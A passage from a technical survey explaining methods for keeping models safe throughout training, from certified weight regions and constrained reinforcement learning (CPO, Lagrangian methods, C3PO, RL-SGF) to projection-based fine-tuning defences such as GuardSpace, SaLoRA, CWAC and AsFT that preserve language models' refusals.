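δ-safety is defined using an average over all possible examples, but a developer has only a sample. For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin to subtract from the minimum computed on the sample as √(ln(1/β)/2N), where N is the number of examples and β the accepted chance of error. With β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 points for 10,000. One correction covers every weight setting in the box, and so every update of the run, whereas checking each step separately adds to the chance of error with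 every check.

The formula applies only to examples the search has not used, because the search fits the box to any examples it uses. Checking ten saved boxes on the same 1,000 examples raises the margin to 5.1 points.

Even a perfect certificate covers only one property on one kind of input. The hate-speech classifier could keep its accuracy on Jigsaw but get worse at detecting abuse on another website, or start treating two dialects differently. The certificate also bounds only an average, so it has the weakness that Entesari and Fazlyab point out. A developer can certify several properties and intersect the boxes, but each added property leaves less room for training.

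### Larger networks

Work from 2026 has tightened the bounds and reached larger models, though only for small parts of them. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a verification tool that tracks the effects of weight changes using regions more flexible than boxes. They tested it on a digit classifier with five hidden layers, changing one layer at a time. When each weight could move by 0.2% of its layer's weight range, the tool verified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The computation required rises steeply when the changes affect wide layers or several layers at once.

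The result closest to language-model scale is in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026). They looked for weights in a compressed model that can change sign or become zero without changing its predictions. Their method compares the gap in score between the chosen word and each rival with the most that the permitted edits could together change that gap. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, they found 27,550 weights in the output layer that can change sign in any combination. From tests on 8,192 new pieces of text, they estimated with 98% confidence that the chance of any permitted combination changing a prediction is below 0.26%.

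That is about 0.0004% of the model's weights, and all the others stay fixed. The edits also come from a short list, whereas training can move a weight to any value. But the property is strict, since an unchanged prediction implies unchanged behaviour on that text.

Limiting how far all the weights move is much easier than proving what that limit means for behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within a declared size, without revealing the weights. Checking the proof for GPT-2 takes about 10 milliseconds. A model's publisher could use such a proof to confirm that a customer stayed inside a permitted region. Drawing a conclusion about safety from the proof requires a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much behaviour can change per unit of movement in the weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned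 LLMs* (2026) uses such a constant to derive a limit on a model's rate of unsafe answers, but does not estimate the constant and states that the result is not a safety certificate.

Other researchers measure the safe region by sampling. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) moves a model's weights in 100 random directions and records how far they can go before attacks succeed. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge of this region, which the paper calls the safety basin. But random directions are almost perpendicular to the safety gradient, so the basin can look wide in all 100 directions and still be narrow in the direction training takes.

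Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, bound the probability that a particular run makes a model forget a particular fact, rather than proving something about a whole region of weights. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights with LoRA, took measurements during a trial run, and then repeated the training with the data in different orders. Their full bound held in all 112 combinations of model, data and settings. It certifies only facts whose sensitivity to the updates changes little during the run. The runs used plain gradient descent and lasted 40 or 80 steps. Under Adam, the measurements became unpredictable after about ten steps.

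## Reinforcement learning: keeping expected cost bounded at every policy update

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, so every intermediate version acts in its environment. If the tenth version of a factory robot swings its arm too wide, it can injure someone, even if the thousandth version is safe. Certified regions are little help because they bound a network's errors on a fixed set of inputs, while a robot's behaviour determines which situations it meets next.

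### Constrained Markov decision processes

The system that acts is called the agent. At each time step it observes a state *s*, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action *a*. Its policy π, usually determined by the weights of a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process. One run from start to finish is an episode.

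The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit *d*. The cost is often 1 when the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Let J_C(π) be the expected discounted sum of costs under policy π. The safe set contains the policies with

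J_C(π) ≤ d

so the constraint function *g* from the barrier methods is now J_C − d.

This limit applies to an average over episodes, and it is seldom zero. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps and the limit, without discounting, is 25 unsafe steps. A policy meets the limit if it takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, but also if it takes none in 39 episodes out of 40 and is unsafe at every step of the other.

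### Deriving Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) introduced CPO, the best-known method for keeping every policy near or below the limit. CPO has to predict the cost of a new policy π′ using only data from the current policy π.

The prediction uses the cost advantage A(s, a). This is the extra future cost the agent should expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows π, compared with following π from the start. An exact identity connects the costs of the two policies:

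J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with states and actions from π′

The agent cannot compute the right-hand side without running π′, because it depends on which states π′ visits. Achiam and colleagues therefore average over the states that π visits and use π′ only to choose the actions. The agent can estimate this surrogate from existing data by giving more weight to recorded actions that π′ would take more often than π would.

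The surrogate ignores the fact that a new policy leads to new states. To bound the resulting error, let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage under π′. The error is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two policies' state distributions. Achiam and colleagues prove that this difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. Together, these facts give

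J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2γε E[D_TV] / (1 − γ)²

where the states now come from π and the actions from π′. The square appears because costs add up over time and because a changed action also alters the states that follow it.

CPO keeps the last term in check with a trust region, a limit on how far one update may change the policy. It requires the average KL divergence between the new and old policies to be at most δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the average D_TV is then at most √(δ/2). Each update chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy

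- J_C(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- average KL divergence ≤ δ

Substituting both conditions into the bound gives the worst case for the new policy:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Unlike the error in plain projection, this excess does not accumulate over the run, because every update starts from the current policy's cost and requires the predicted cost to be within the limit.

### Why the bound is empty at ordinary settings

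With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100. The theorem permits an excess 14 times that maximum, so it excludes no policy. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the maximum total to 200 and the permitted excess to about 5,600. Their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10.

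The value of ε depends on the two policies, but 1 is not an extreme choice. If a single action can lead to unsafe behaviour for the rest of the episode, its advantage can approach 100. In the first example, ε would have to be below about 0.07 for the bound to exclude anything. Although ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, it depends on the worst state, and the trust region restricts only the average change across states.

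Smaller steps could also make the bound useful, but keeping the excess to 1 when ε = 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller than the usual setting. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that subtracts the worst-case error in advance from the room left under the limit. With this update, a run that starts from a safe policy would never exceed the limit, but they expected the steps to be too small for practical use, and CPO omits the safety margin.

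The working algorithm also approximates reward and cost as linear in the weights, estimates both from sampled episodes, and shortens the step if the sample shows that the predicted cost is too high. If no permitted step exists, the update ignores reward and only lowers cost. CPO is therefore close to the linearised constraint described earlier, with a trust region to limit the error, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

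### From the first robot tests to Safety Gym

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but incurred a cost when it left a narrow strip across the middle. In the other, the point and the ant collected apples while avoiding bombs. The largest policy network had about 9,000 weights.

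They compared CPO with a primal-dual method, also called a Lagrangian method. The method applies an adaptive penalty, so it maximises reward minus λ times cost and adjusts the penalty weight λ after each update:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

where α sets how fast λ changes. CPO instead calculates a new penalty weight at every update, large enough to keep the predicted cost within the limit.

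CPO approximately enforced the limit in every environment and followed it almost exactly in the simpler ones. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In the ant's circle task, it looked safe until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting with a very large λ kept the point robot within the limit but substantially reduced its reward.

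A fixed penalty was even harder to set. With a weight of 1, the ant incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A constraint avoids this guesswork because the developer chooses the acceptable cost directly.

In most of these tests, CPO limited a stricter quantity than the true cost. Achiam and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and added it to the cost. This addition almost completely cancelled out CPO's approximation errors, though CPO nearly met the limit without it.

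A larger test in 2019 reversed the ranking. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Eighteen of the environments have safety costs. The robots were a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo", and the layout changed at the start of every episode. Each episode had 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps.

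The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with three runs in each. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that don't account for cost unless someone adds a penalty. All figures are relative to plain PPO, which scores 1. "Final excess" is how far the policy's cost exceeds the limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" covers the whole run.

| Method | Return | Final excess | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
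| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO's final policies exceeded the limit by 59% of the amount that policies trained without a constraint did, while the Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it. CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but mostly with policies that violated the limit. On the Doggo robot, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than plain PPO did. The Lagrangian methods stayed near the limit there but learned almost nothing, with returns of 0% and 5% of PPO's.

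Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that their environments were harder than the 2017 ones. They left out the network that predicts unsafe states, which may have contributed to the failures, although CPO had nearly met its limits without it in 2017. They tuned every method by hand and warn that none of the results shows a method at its best.

The Lagrangian methods' low final excess does not show that they were safe throughout training. Even the cost rate is an average over the run, so many cautious policies can offset a few very unsafe ones. Ray and colleagues also point to a more basic obstacle, which is that an agent with no model of its environment and no record of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn what to avoid.

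They also answer the objection that constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost function, which can be just as harmful if badly written. A system can learn costs from examples, just as it can learn rewards. And a rule such as "do not hit a person" applies to many tasks, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

### Projection and a learned optimiser

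*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits CPO's update into two steps. The method, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region, ignoring cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. The second step always gives the algorithm a way to return after a violation, so PCPO needs no separate recovery rule.

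If the current policy is safe, PCPO has the same worst-case excess over the limit as CPO, so its bound is vacuous at the same settings. If the policy is already over the limit, the bound gets looser as the violation grows. In tests on two robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks, Yang and colleagues report less than a third as much constraint violation as earlier methods and about 15% more reward. Since the guarantee is no stronger, the improvement must come from how the updates behave in practice.

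Sun and colleagues worried that projected steps might not improve performance, so FISAR, their barrier method, uses a second network to propose the updates. This network takes past gradients as input and learns to maximise reward over a whole sequence of updates, so it can propose updates that temporarily lower reward. FISAR then projects each proposed update so that it satisfies the barrier condition.

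FISAR's proof of forward invariance covers only continuous motion, so the method relies on a small learning rate. The second network also has to be trained first, by repeatedly training policies from random weights. Those policies have no guarantee of being safe at the start, so this stage should be run in a simulator. The experiments covered small numerical problems and steering an agent around obstacles.

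### Log barriers and the cost of staying safe

A log-barrier method adds a term such as μ log(d − J_C(π)) to the reward, where μ is a small positive number. As the expected cost J_C(π) approaches the limit d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no gain in reward can make up for reaching the limit. The starting policy must be safe because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. As with other barriers, a large step can still take the cost past the limit.

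The barrier also changes which policy is best. Suppose the reward is x and the limit requires x ≤ 1. The best permitted value is 1, but with a barrier coefficient μ of 0.1, the objective becomes x + 0.1 log(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.9. Reducing μ moves the solution towards 1, and the solutions for different values of μ form the central path.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that following the central path can make training safer without lowering the final return. An agent that reaches the cost limit too early may get stuck there with a mediocre policy, or swing back and forth across the limit. An agent that approaches gradually has more room to find a better policy first. This difference can matter with neural networks, but not in small problems with a known environment, because those reduce to linear programs, which have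 no inferior local solutions.

Their method, C3PO, adds a penalty to PPO whenever an update would use more than a set share of the remaining room below the limit. They set this share to 5%, or ηκ = 0.05 in the barrier condition. Unlike a logarithm, the penalty is also defined for unsafe policies, so training can start from one. They prove that a large enough penalty gives the same solution as a strict constraint, but the proof applies only to convex problems, and neural-network training is not convex.

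Milosevic and colleagues trained C3PO on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps per task and a cost limit of 25. C3PO stayed within the limit for most of training, and its final average cost was below 25 on six tasks. On the other two, it was 37.9 and 53.4. CPO, which did poorly in Safety Gym, did much better here, with final costs between 16 and 34.

C3PO and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty both finished within the cost limit on three tasks. C3PO's return was 19% lower on one and 7% lower on another, but on the third, which involved pushing a box, it was 4.5 compared with 0.6 for PPO. Enforcing a limit throughout training therefore need not lower the final return, though it may do so on some tasks. C3PO also ended some tasks far below the limit, with a cost of only 1.2 on the humanoid, so it may have given up reward it could have obtained safely.

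### Safe gradient flow from sampled episodes

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) introduced RL-SGF, which has a more direct guarantee for each update. RL-SGF predates the off-policy method described earlier. Both methods combine a quadratic margin with a calculation of how many episodes the agent must run before each update.

Let *n* be the number of weights, σ a bound on the noise in the gradient estimate from one episode, and M the margin for error. For the new policy to be safe with probability at least 1 − 2q, the number of episodes N must exceed

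2nσ² ln(n/q) / M²

A similar condition covers noise in the cost. The margin M shrinks when the policy is close to the limit and the update is small. Training usually ends this way, because the policy with the highest reward often lies on the edge of the safe set.

The formula can require a lot of data. With 800 weights and a 95% probability of safety, it gives about 17,000 episodes per update, even if M is as large as σ. With 7 billion weights, it gives about 370 billion episodes. Mestres and colleagues used 100 episodes in their experiment with 800 weights.

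In that experiment, an agent moved across a square towards a target while avoiding five obstacles. Over five runs of 1,500 updates, 99.96% of RL-SGF's policies had an estimated cost within the limit, compared with 99.88% for a simplified version of CPO, a difference of about six policies out of 7,500. The figure for a primal-dual method was 27% when λ started at 0 and 85% when it started at 4. RL-SGF also had the highest reward. With only ten episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of its policies broke the limit, which suggests that the formula is very conservative for this task.

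A policy that met the limit could still collide. Mestres and colleagues defined the cost so that, with almost no discounting, such a policy collides with probability at most βT, where β is a parameter they chose and T is the number of steps. With β = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 50%. In a second experiment, with a robot that had to steer, β was 0.05 and the bound was above 100%, so it gave no guarantee. The policies may have collided much less often than these bounds allow.

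The two experiments also show how hard it can be to find a safe starting policy. For the first, Mestres and colleagues built one by hand, using the obstacles' positions to push the agent away from them. For the steering robot, the only obvious safe policy was to stand still, so they began with random weights, which usually gave an unsafe policy. RL-SGF recovered, and 99.83% of its policies met the limit, but the proof covers recovery only when the violation is small.

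The off-policy version by Mestres and colleagues can reuse episodes from earlier policies and handle several constraints at once. They proved that it converges with probability 1 to a point that satisfies the usual conditions for a constrained optimum, and tested it on navigation and on balancing a pole on a cart.

A language model that already refuses harmful requests can serve as the safe starting policy, which gives it an advantage over these robots. Its size is the greater obstacle, since the policies in RL-SGF's navigation tests had at most 8,000 weights.

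### Language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty on KL divergence to keep it close to the original model. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a separate cost model that scores how harmful a response is. It maximises helpfulness while requiring the expected cost to stay below a limit, and it adjusts λ, the weight on the cost, with a primal-dual method.

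In the simplest version, the prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends after that action. The model cannot influence which prompt comes next, so γ is effectively zero, CPO's worst-case excess vanishes, and the surrogate predicts the expected cost exactly. There are still errors from linearising the cost, sampling responses and using an imperfect cost model. If the model acts over many steps, for instance by running programs and reading the results, its actions affect later states and the long-horizon problem returns.

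Safe RLHF does not use this opportunity to control each update. Its penalty weight, λ, and the cost can oscillate. While the cost is above its limit, λ rises. By the time the cost has fallen back to the limit, λ is too large and pushes the cost lower still. Then λ falls, and the cost climbs again.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with a simple system. With one variable on each side, its updates are

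x_new = x + αy and y_new = y − αx

The solution is at (0, 0), but every step moves along a tangent to the circle centered there, so it ends slightly farther away. With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The average of all the positions may converge even when the latest position does not, but developers release a particular model rather than an average.

The optimistic method of Li and colleagues bases each update on a prediction of the next change. In their language-model experiment, they replaced the latest gradient for λ with twice that gradient minus the previous one, so λ began to change more slowly before the cost reached its limit. They prove that in an idealised setting, where training can choose any probability for each response, the latest policy converges to the best permitted one. With a neural network, they prove only that it gets within some distance of that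 policy, and that distance depends on the errors in the updates.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-weight model, with about 27,000 training prompts and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version ended within the safety limit and scored better on both helpfulness and safety. The final evaluation also used reward and cost models, so it does not show whether an independent judge would find fewer unsafe answers.

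Convergence of the latest policy, or last iterate, describes where training eventually goes, but it does not bound the cost of earlier policies. The best permitted policy often lies exactly on the cost limit, and training can approach it through policies that exceed that limit.

Li and colleagues' two-response example shows how large the violation can be. One response earns a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, but the model may give the first at most 30% of the time. The original model gives it exactly 30% of the time, which is also the best permitted policy with the KL penalty. If training starts from this model with λ = 0 and uses their step sizes, the optimistic method raises the first response's probability to 44% after one update, then to 56%, 63% and 67%, before λ is large enough to bring it back down.

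## Fine-tuning experiments with safety directions computed once

Before fine-tuning a language model, a developer can run it on harmful prompts and record the activations at each layer. Several methods use these activations to compute, once, which weight changes would disturb the model's refusals, and then keep those changes out of every update. They add little computation to training because they don't need a safety gradient at each step. In the ideal case, their guarantee is exact rather than first-order.

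### The null-space condition

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a list of input numbers by a weight matrix W. Let X be a matrix whose columns are the inputs one layer receives while the model reads harmful prompts, with one column per token (a word or part of a word). If training changes W by ΔW, the layer's output on these inputs becomes

(W + ΔW)X = WX + ΔW·X

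The output stays the same if ΔW·X = 0, which means every row of ΔW is perpendicular to every column of X. The directions perpendicular to all the columns form the null space of the recorded inputs.

Take a layer with three inputs and one output, with W = (2, 1, 3), and two recorded inputs, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The output is 3 on both. Only multiples of (1, −1, 0) are perpendicular to both inputs, and the matrix that projects onto this direction is

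```
P =   0.5  −0.5   0
     −0.5   0.5   0
      0     0     0
```

If the task update is ΔW = (0.4, 0, 0.2), multiplying it by P gives (0.2, −0.2, 0). The new weights, (2.2, 0.8, 3), still give 3 on both recorded inputs. On the input (1, 0, 0), the output rises from 2 to 2.2, so the layer can still learn. But its output can't change on any combination of the recorded inputs, such as (2, 2, 5).

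The result extends to the whole model by induction. On a recorded prompt, the first layer receives its recorded inputs and gives its old outputs. The steps between linear layers, such as attention and activation functions, are unchanged, so the second layer also receives its recorded inputs. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the model's output on the recorded prompts stays exactly the same. This guarantee holds for weight changes of any size, so curvature does not affect it. The null space also stays valid throughout training because the recorded inputs do not change.

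X can have very many columns, so the methods work with C = XXᵀ, a square matrix whose size depends only on the number of inputs to the layer. Its eigenvectors are the directions that C only scales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space, because for any direction v, vᵀCv is the squared length of vᵀX. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0.

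### Building the projection into the adapter

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this ideal. Ordinary LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. The paper's method, GuardSpace, adds BAP instead, where P is a fixed matrix. Since PX = 0, the adapter contributes nothing on the recorded prompts, whatever values the optimiser gives A and B. Momentum and rescaling, which can undo the projection of a gradient, are therefore harmless here. To set the starting values of A and B, GuardSpace ranks the components of each weight matrix by how strongly harmful prompts activate them. It builds A and B from the 128 lowest-ranked components, trains those and freezes the rest.

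In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ordinary LoRA raised the harmful score from 4.4% to 56%, while GuardSpace ended at 3.6%. The model trained with GuardSpace also solved more of the maths problems, 28.0% against 23.8%. The harmful score was 52% without the projector and 5.2% with the projector but ordinary starting values, so the projector accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

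The experiments also measured safety during the run, which few papers do. They tested the model after each of ten epochs on HEx-PHI, another collection of harmful requests. With the projector, the share of successful attacks stayed near its lowest level. Without it, the share rose above 20% after about seven epochs. With a random projector it was close to 100% throughout, so the benefit comes from the particular directions and not from restricting movement in general. Because the tests ran only once per epoch, many updates went unchecked.

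### Where practice departs from the proof

A layer may have no exact null space. Most layers in Llama-2-7B take 4,096-dimensional inputs, and Zhang and colleagues record 520 prompts. At ten tokens each, these give 5,200 columns, which is generally enough to span the whole space. A practical method therefore has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. If the largest eigenvalue treated as zero is τ, the layer's outputs on the recorded prompts can change by up to √τ times the size of the weight change. The next layer then receives slightly different inputs, so the induction holds only approximately.

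Another limitation is that GuardSpace records harmful prompts without the model's replies, so even a perfect projection would fix only the probabilities of the first token of each reply. Later tokens produce new activations (the numbers passing between layers), which the recording does not contain. Fixing the first token may still help a lot, because current models' refusals depend heavily on how the reply begins.

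Developers care most about harmful prompts whose activations were not recorded. The projection protects these prompts to the extent that their activations resemble the recorded ones. In the small example, the input (1, 0.8, 0) is close to the recorded input (1, 1, 0). The projected change moves its output from 2.8 to 2.84, while the unprojected change would have moved it to 3.2.

A recording must therefore be varied enough to cover what users might ask. When Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 120 prompts, the harmful score after GSM8K training was 24.8%. With 220 prompts it was 4.4%, and adding more made little difference. In another test, they recorded hateful prompts about gender, sexuality, race, nationality and religion, and tested on prompts about disability. The harmful score was 0.59% before training and stayed the same after training with GuardSpace, but rose to 34.4% after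 ordinary LoRA.

GuardSpace protected less completely on other collections, greatly reducing the change in behaviour on new prompts without eliminating it. The harmful score on HEx-PHI rose from 15.2% before training to 18.8% after GuardSpace, and the attack success rate on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful prompts, rose from 8.0% to 12.9%. With ordinary LoRA, they reached 59.1% and 77.8%. Activations on 180 harmful test prompts moved by an average distance of 1.74 with GuardSpace and 9.71 with LoRA.

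### Protecting outputs instead of inputs

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) puts the projection on the output side of the adapter. It adds (I − UUᵀ)BA to the weights, where I is the identity matrix. The columns of U are the 32 directions in which the layer's outputs are strongest when it processes about 300 harmful prompts and their refusals. For any given input, the adapter cannot change the layer's output along those directions.

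GuardSpace protects a layer's entire output, but only on inputs like the recorded ones, whereas SaLoRA protects 32 of the thousands of output directions on every input. With SaLoRA, the rest of the output can change even on the recorded prompts, so later layers receive new inputs and the induction argument does not apply.

The idea came from an experiment with linear probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts, paired with safe replies, from harmless ones. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the same probes were over 10% less accurate at every layer, but after SaLoRA their accuracy was close to the original. This suggests the method preserves the internal signals of a harmful request, though a probe can detect a signal that the model no longer uses.

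To test behaviour, they fine-tuned four models on Alpaca for one epoch and measured the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA prevented most of the damage in the Llama models, but their scores still rose. Mistral became safer than it was before training, so its behaviour still changed. The test prompts and the prompts for U both came from AdvBench, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation.

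The projection also makes the task harder to learn. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues therefore chose starting values from the task data, which raised average accuracy to 62.9%, against 59.2% for LoRA with an adapter of the same size. Preparing the projection and the starting values took about seven minutes for a three-hour training run.

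Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA but left it out of their comparison because it did worse than every other defence in their setup. Their default training data contained harmful examples, while Alpaca is harmless, and this may explain some of the difference. The two papers also used different prompts and judges to measure harmful scores. The next section covers a direct comparison that includes SaLoRA and AsFT, which is a better guide to their relative strength.

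### Constraining only some layers

In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a null-space projection with a penalty on changes in activations. They train all the model's weights instead of an adapter, but apply the projection to only one matrix in each intermediate layer, leaving the others free to change. This matrix, the down-projection, writes the output of the layer's feed-forward block back into the main stream of activations.

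This breaks the induction. To first order, a linear layer's output changes by

W·Δx + ΔW·x

where Δx is the change in its input. The projection keeps the second term near zero on the recorded prompts, but unconstrained matrices earlier in the network can still cause a large Δx. Peng and colleagues conclude that constraining weights alone is not enough. That is true of their design, but if every matrix that trains obeyed the null-space condition exactly, Δx would also be zero on those prompts.

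The penalty on activations is meant to close this gap. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Peng and colleagues picked the 100 features most closely tied to refusal. During training, they ran harmful prompts through the model and penalised any change in these features.

The CWAC method was tested on three tasks with 5,000 harmless examples each. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the average harmful score from 52.5% to 10.8% for Llama-2-7B, from 66.0% to 9.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 64.5% to 24.2% for Mistral-7B. These comparisons show how much damage CWAC prevented, but not whether the models stayed as safe as they were before training.

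In most cases, combining the projection with the activation penalty gives a lower harmful score than using either alone. On Gemma-2-9B, the average harmful score was 17.0% with the projection alone, 20.0% with the penalty alone and 10.1% with both. On Mistral-7B, however, adding the penalty to the projection raised the score from 19.3% to 23.8%.

CWAC also became less effective at higher learning rates. Its harmful score rose from about 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. An exact null-space constraint would give the same output on recorded prompts at any learning rate. Besides the unconstrained matrices, AdamW's rescaling and weight decay may contribute to the increase, because CWAC projects the gradient before they are applied. Momentum does not contribute, because an average of projected gradients stays in the null space.

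Preparing the projection took about 18 minutes for Llama-2-7B, and training the sparse autoencoder took 6.5 hours, but both can be reused for many fine-tuning runs on the same model. Each epoch took less than 10% longer than in ordinary training.

### Why AsFT penalises orthogonal movement

The methods above keep updates perpendicular to the directions they protect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, seem to do the opposite and penalise perpendicular movement. The explanation is that their direction has a different meaning. They subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the aligned chat model. The difference is the path that alignment training took through weight space. AsFT adds this penalty to the task loss:

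λ × (size of the part of ΔW perpendicular to that path)²

A hypothetical model with three weights, x, y and z, shows how the two approaches are related. Alignment training moved the model along x, a small movement along y destroys its refusals, and z has no effect on safety. A method that uses safety gradients or activations on harmful prompts identifies y as the sensitive direction and forbids movement along it. AsFT restricts y without identifying it, because it allows movement along x and discourages movement in every other direction. It therefore also restricts z, which could have been useful for the task.

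Yang and colleagues tested this idea by moving three models' weights in chosen directions until the models became unsafe. Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. For Qwen-2 and Gemma-2, the ratios were about 44 and 67. Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. They also found that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006. This is weaker evidence, because the figure for random directions was also tiny, at 0.0085.

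The main experiment used AG News, a task that involves sorting news stories by topic, with 1,000 training examples. When 20% of the examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 46.8%, compared with 6.0% for AsFT. Averaged over five poison ratios, the two methods had about the same task accuracy, at 83.3% and 83.8%. GSM8K was harder, and AsFT's harmful score there was 14.4% with 10% harmful data. AsFT's penalty is soft, so training can still move in a dangerous direction if doing so lowers the task loss enough.

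Two further tests help settle the apparent contradiction. When Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, harmful scores stayed high however strong the penalty was. They also built a version for developers who have no base model to compare with, which uses harmful data to find harmful directions and, like the other methods, steers training perpendicular to them. Averaged over training sets of 500 to 2,500 examples, this version had a harmful score of 9.0%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% for standard AsFT. So avoiding harmful directions and following the alignment direction both reduced harmful scores, though following the alignment direction reduced them more in this test.

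Standard AsFT needs no safety dataset, but the difference in weights it uses, between the base and chat models, is not purely about safety, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *CSULoRA* (2026) uses the same difference to repair a LoRA adapter after training, so it doesn't protect intermediate checkpoints. It finds the main directions in the difference, keeps the part of the adapter that lies fully within them and shrinks the other parts according to their size.

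### Protecting general ability during safety training

The same mathematics can also protect a model's general abilities during safety training, which often makes the model worse at other things, a loss called the alignment tax. If a developer records general tasks instead of harmful prompts, the null space contains the changes that don't affect the model's behaviour on those tasks, and the developer can limit safety training to those changes.

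Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) do this with reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. They start from GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. Their version, NSPO, records layer inputs on 1,000 examples of common-sense tasks, mathematics and programming, computes a projector from them, and multiplies every safety gradient by it. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so NSPO treats those below 0.0005 as zero. As with the projections described earlier, the update still improves safety to first order unless the projection removes the entire gradient.

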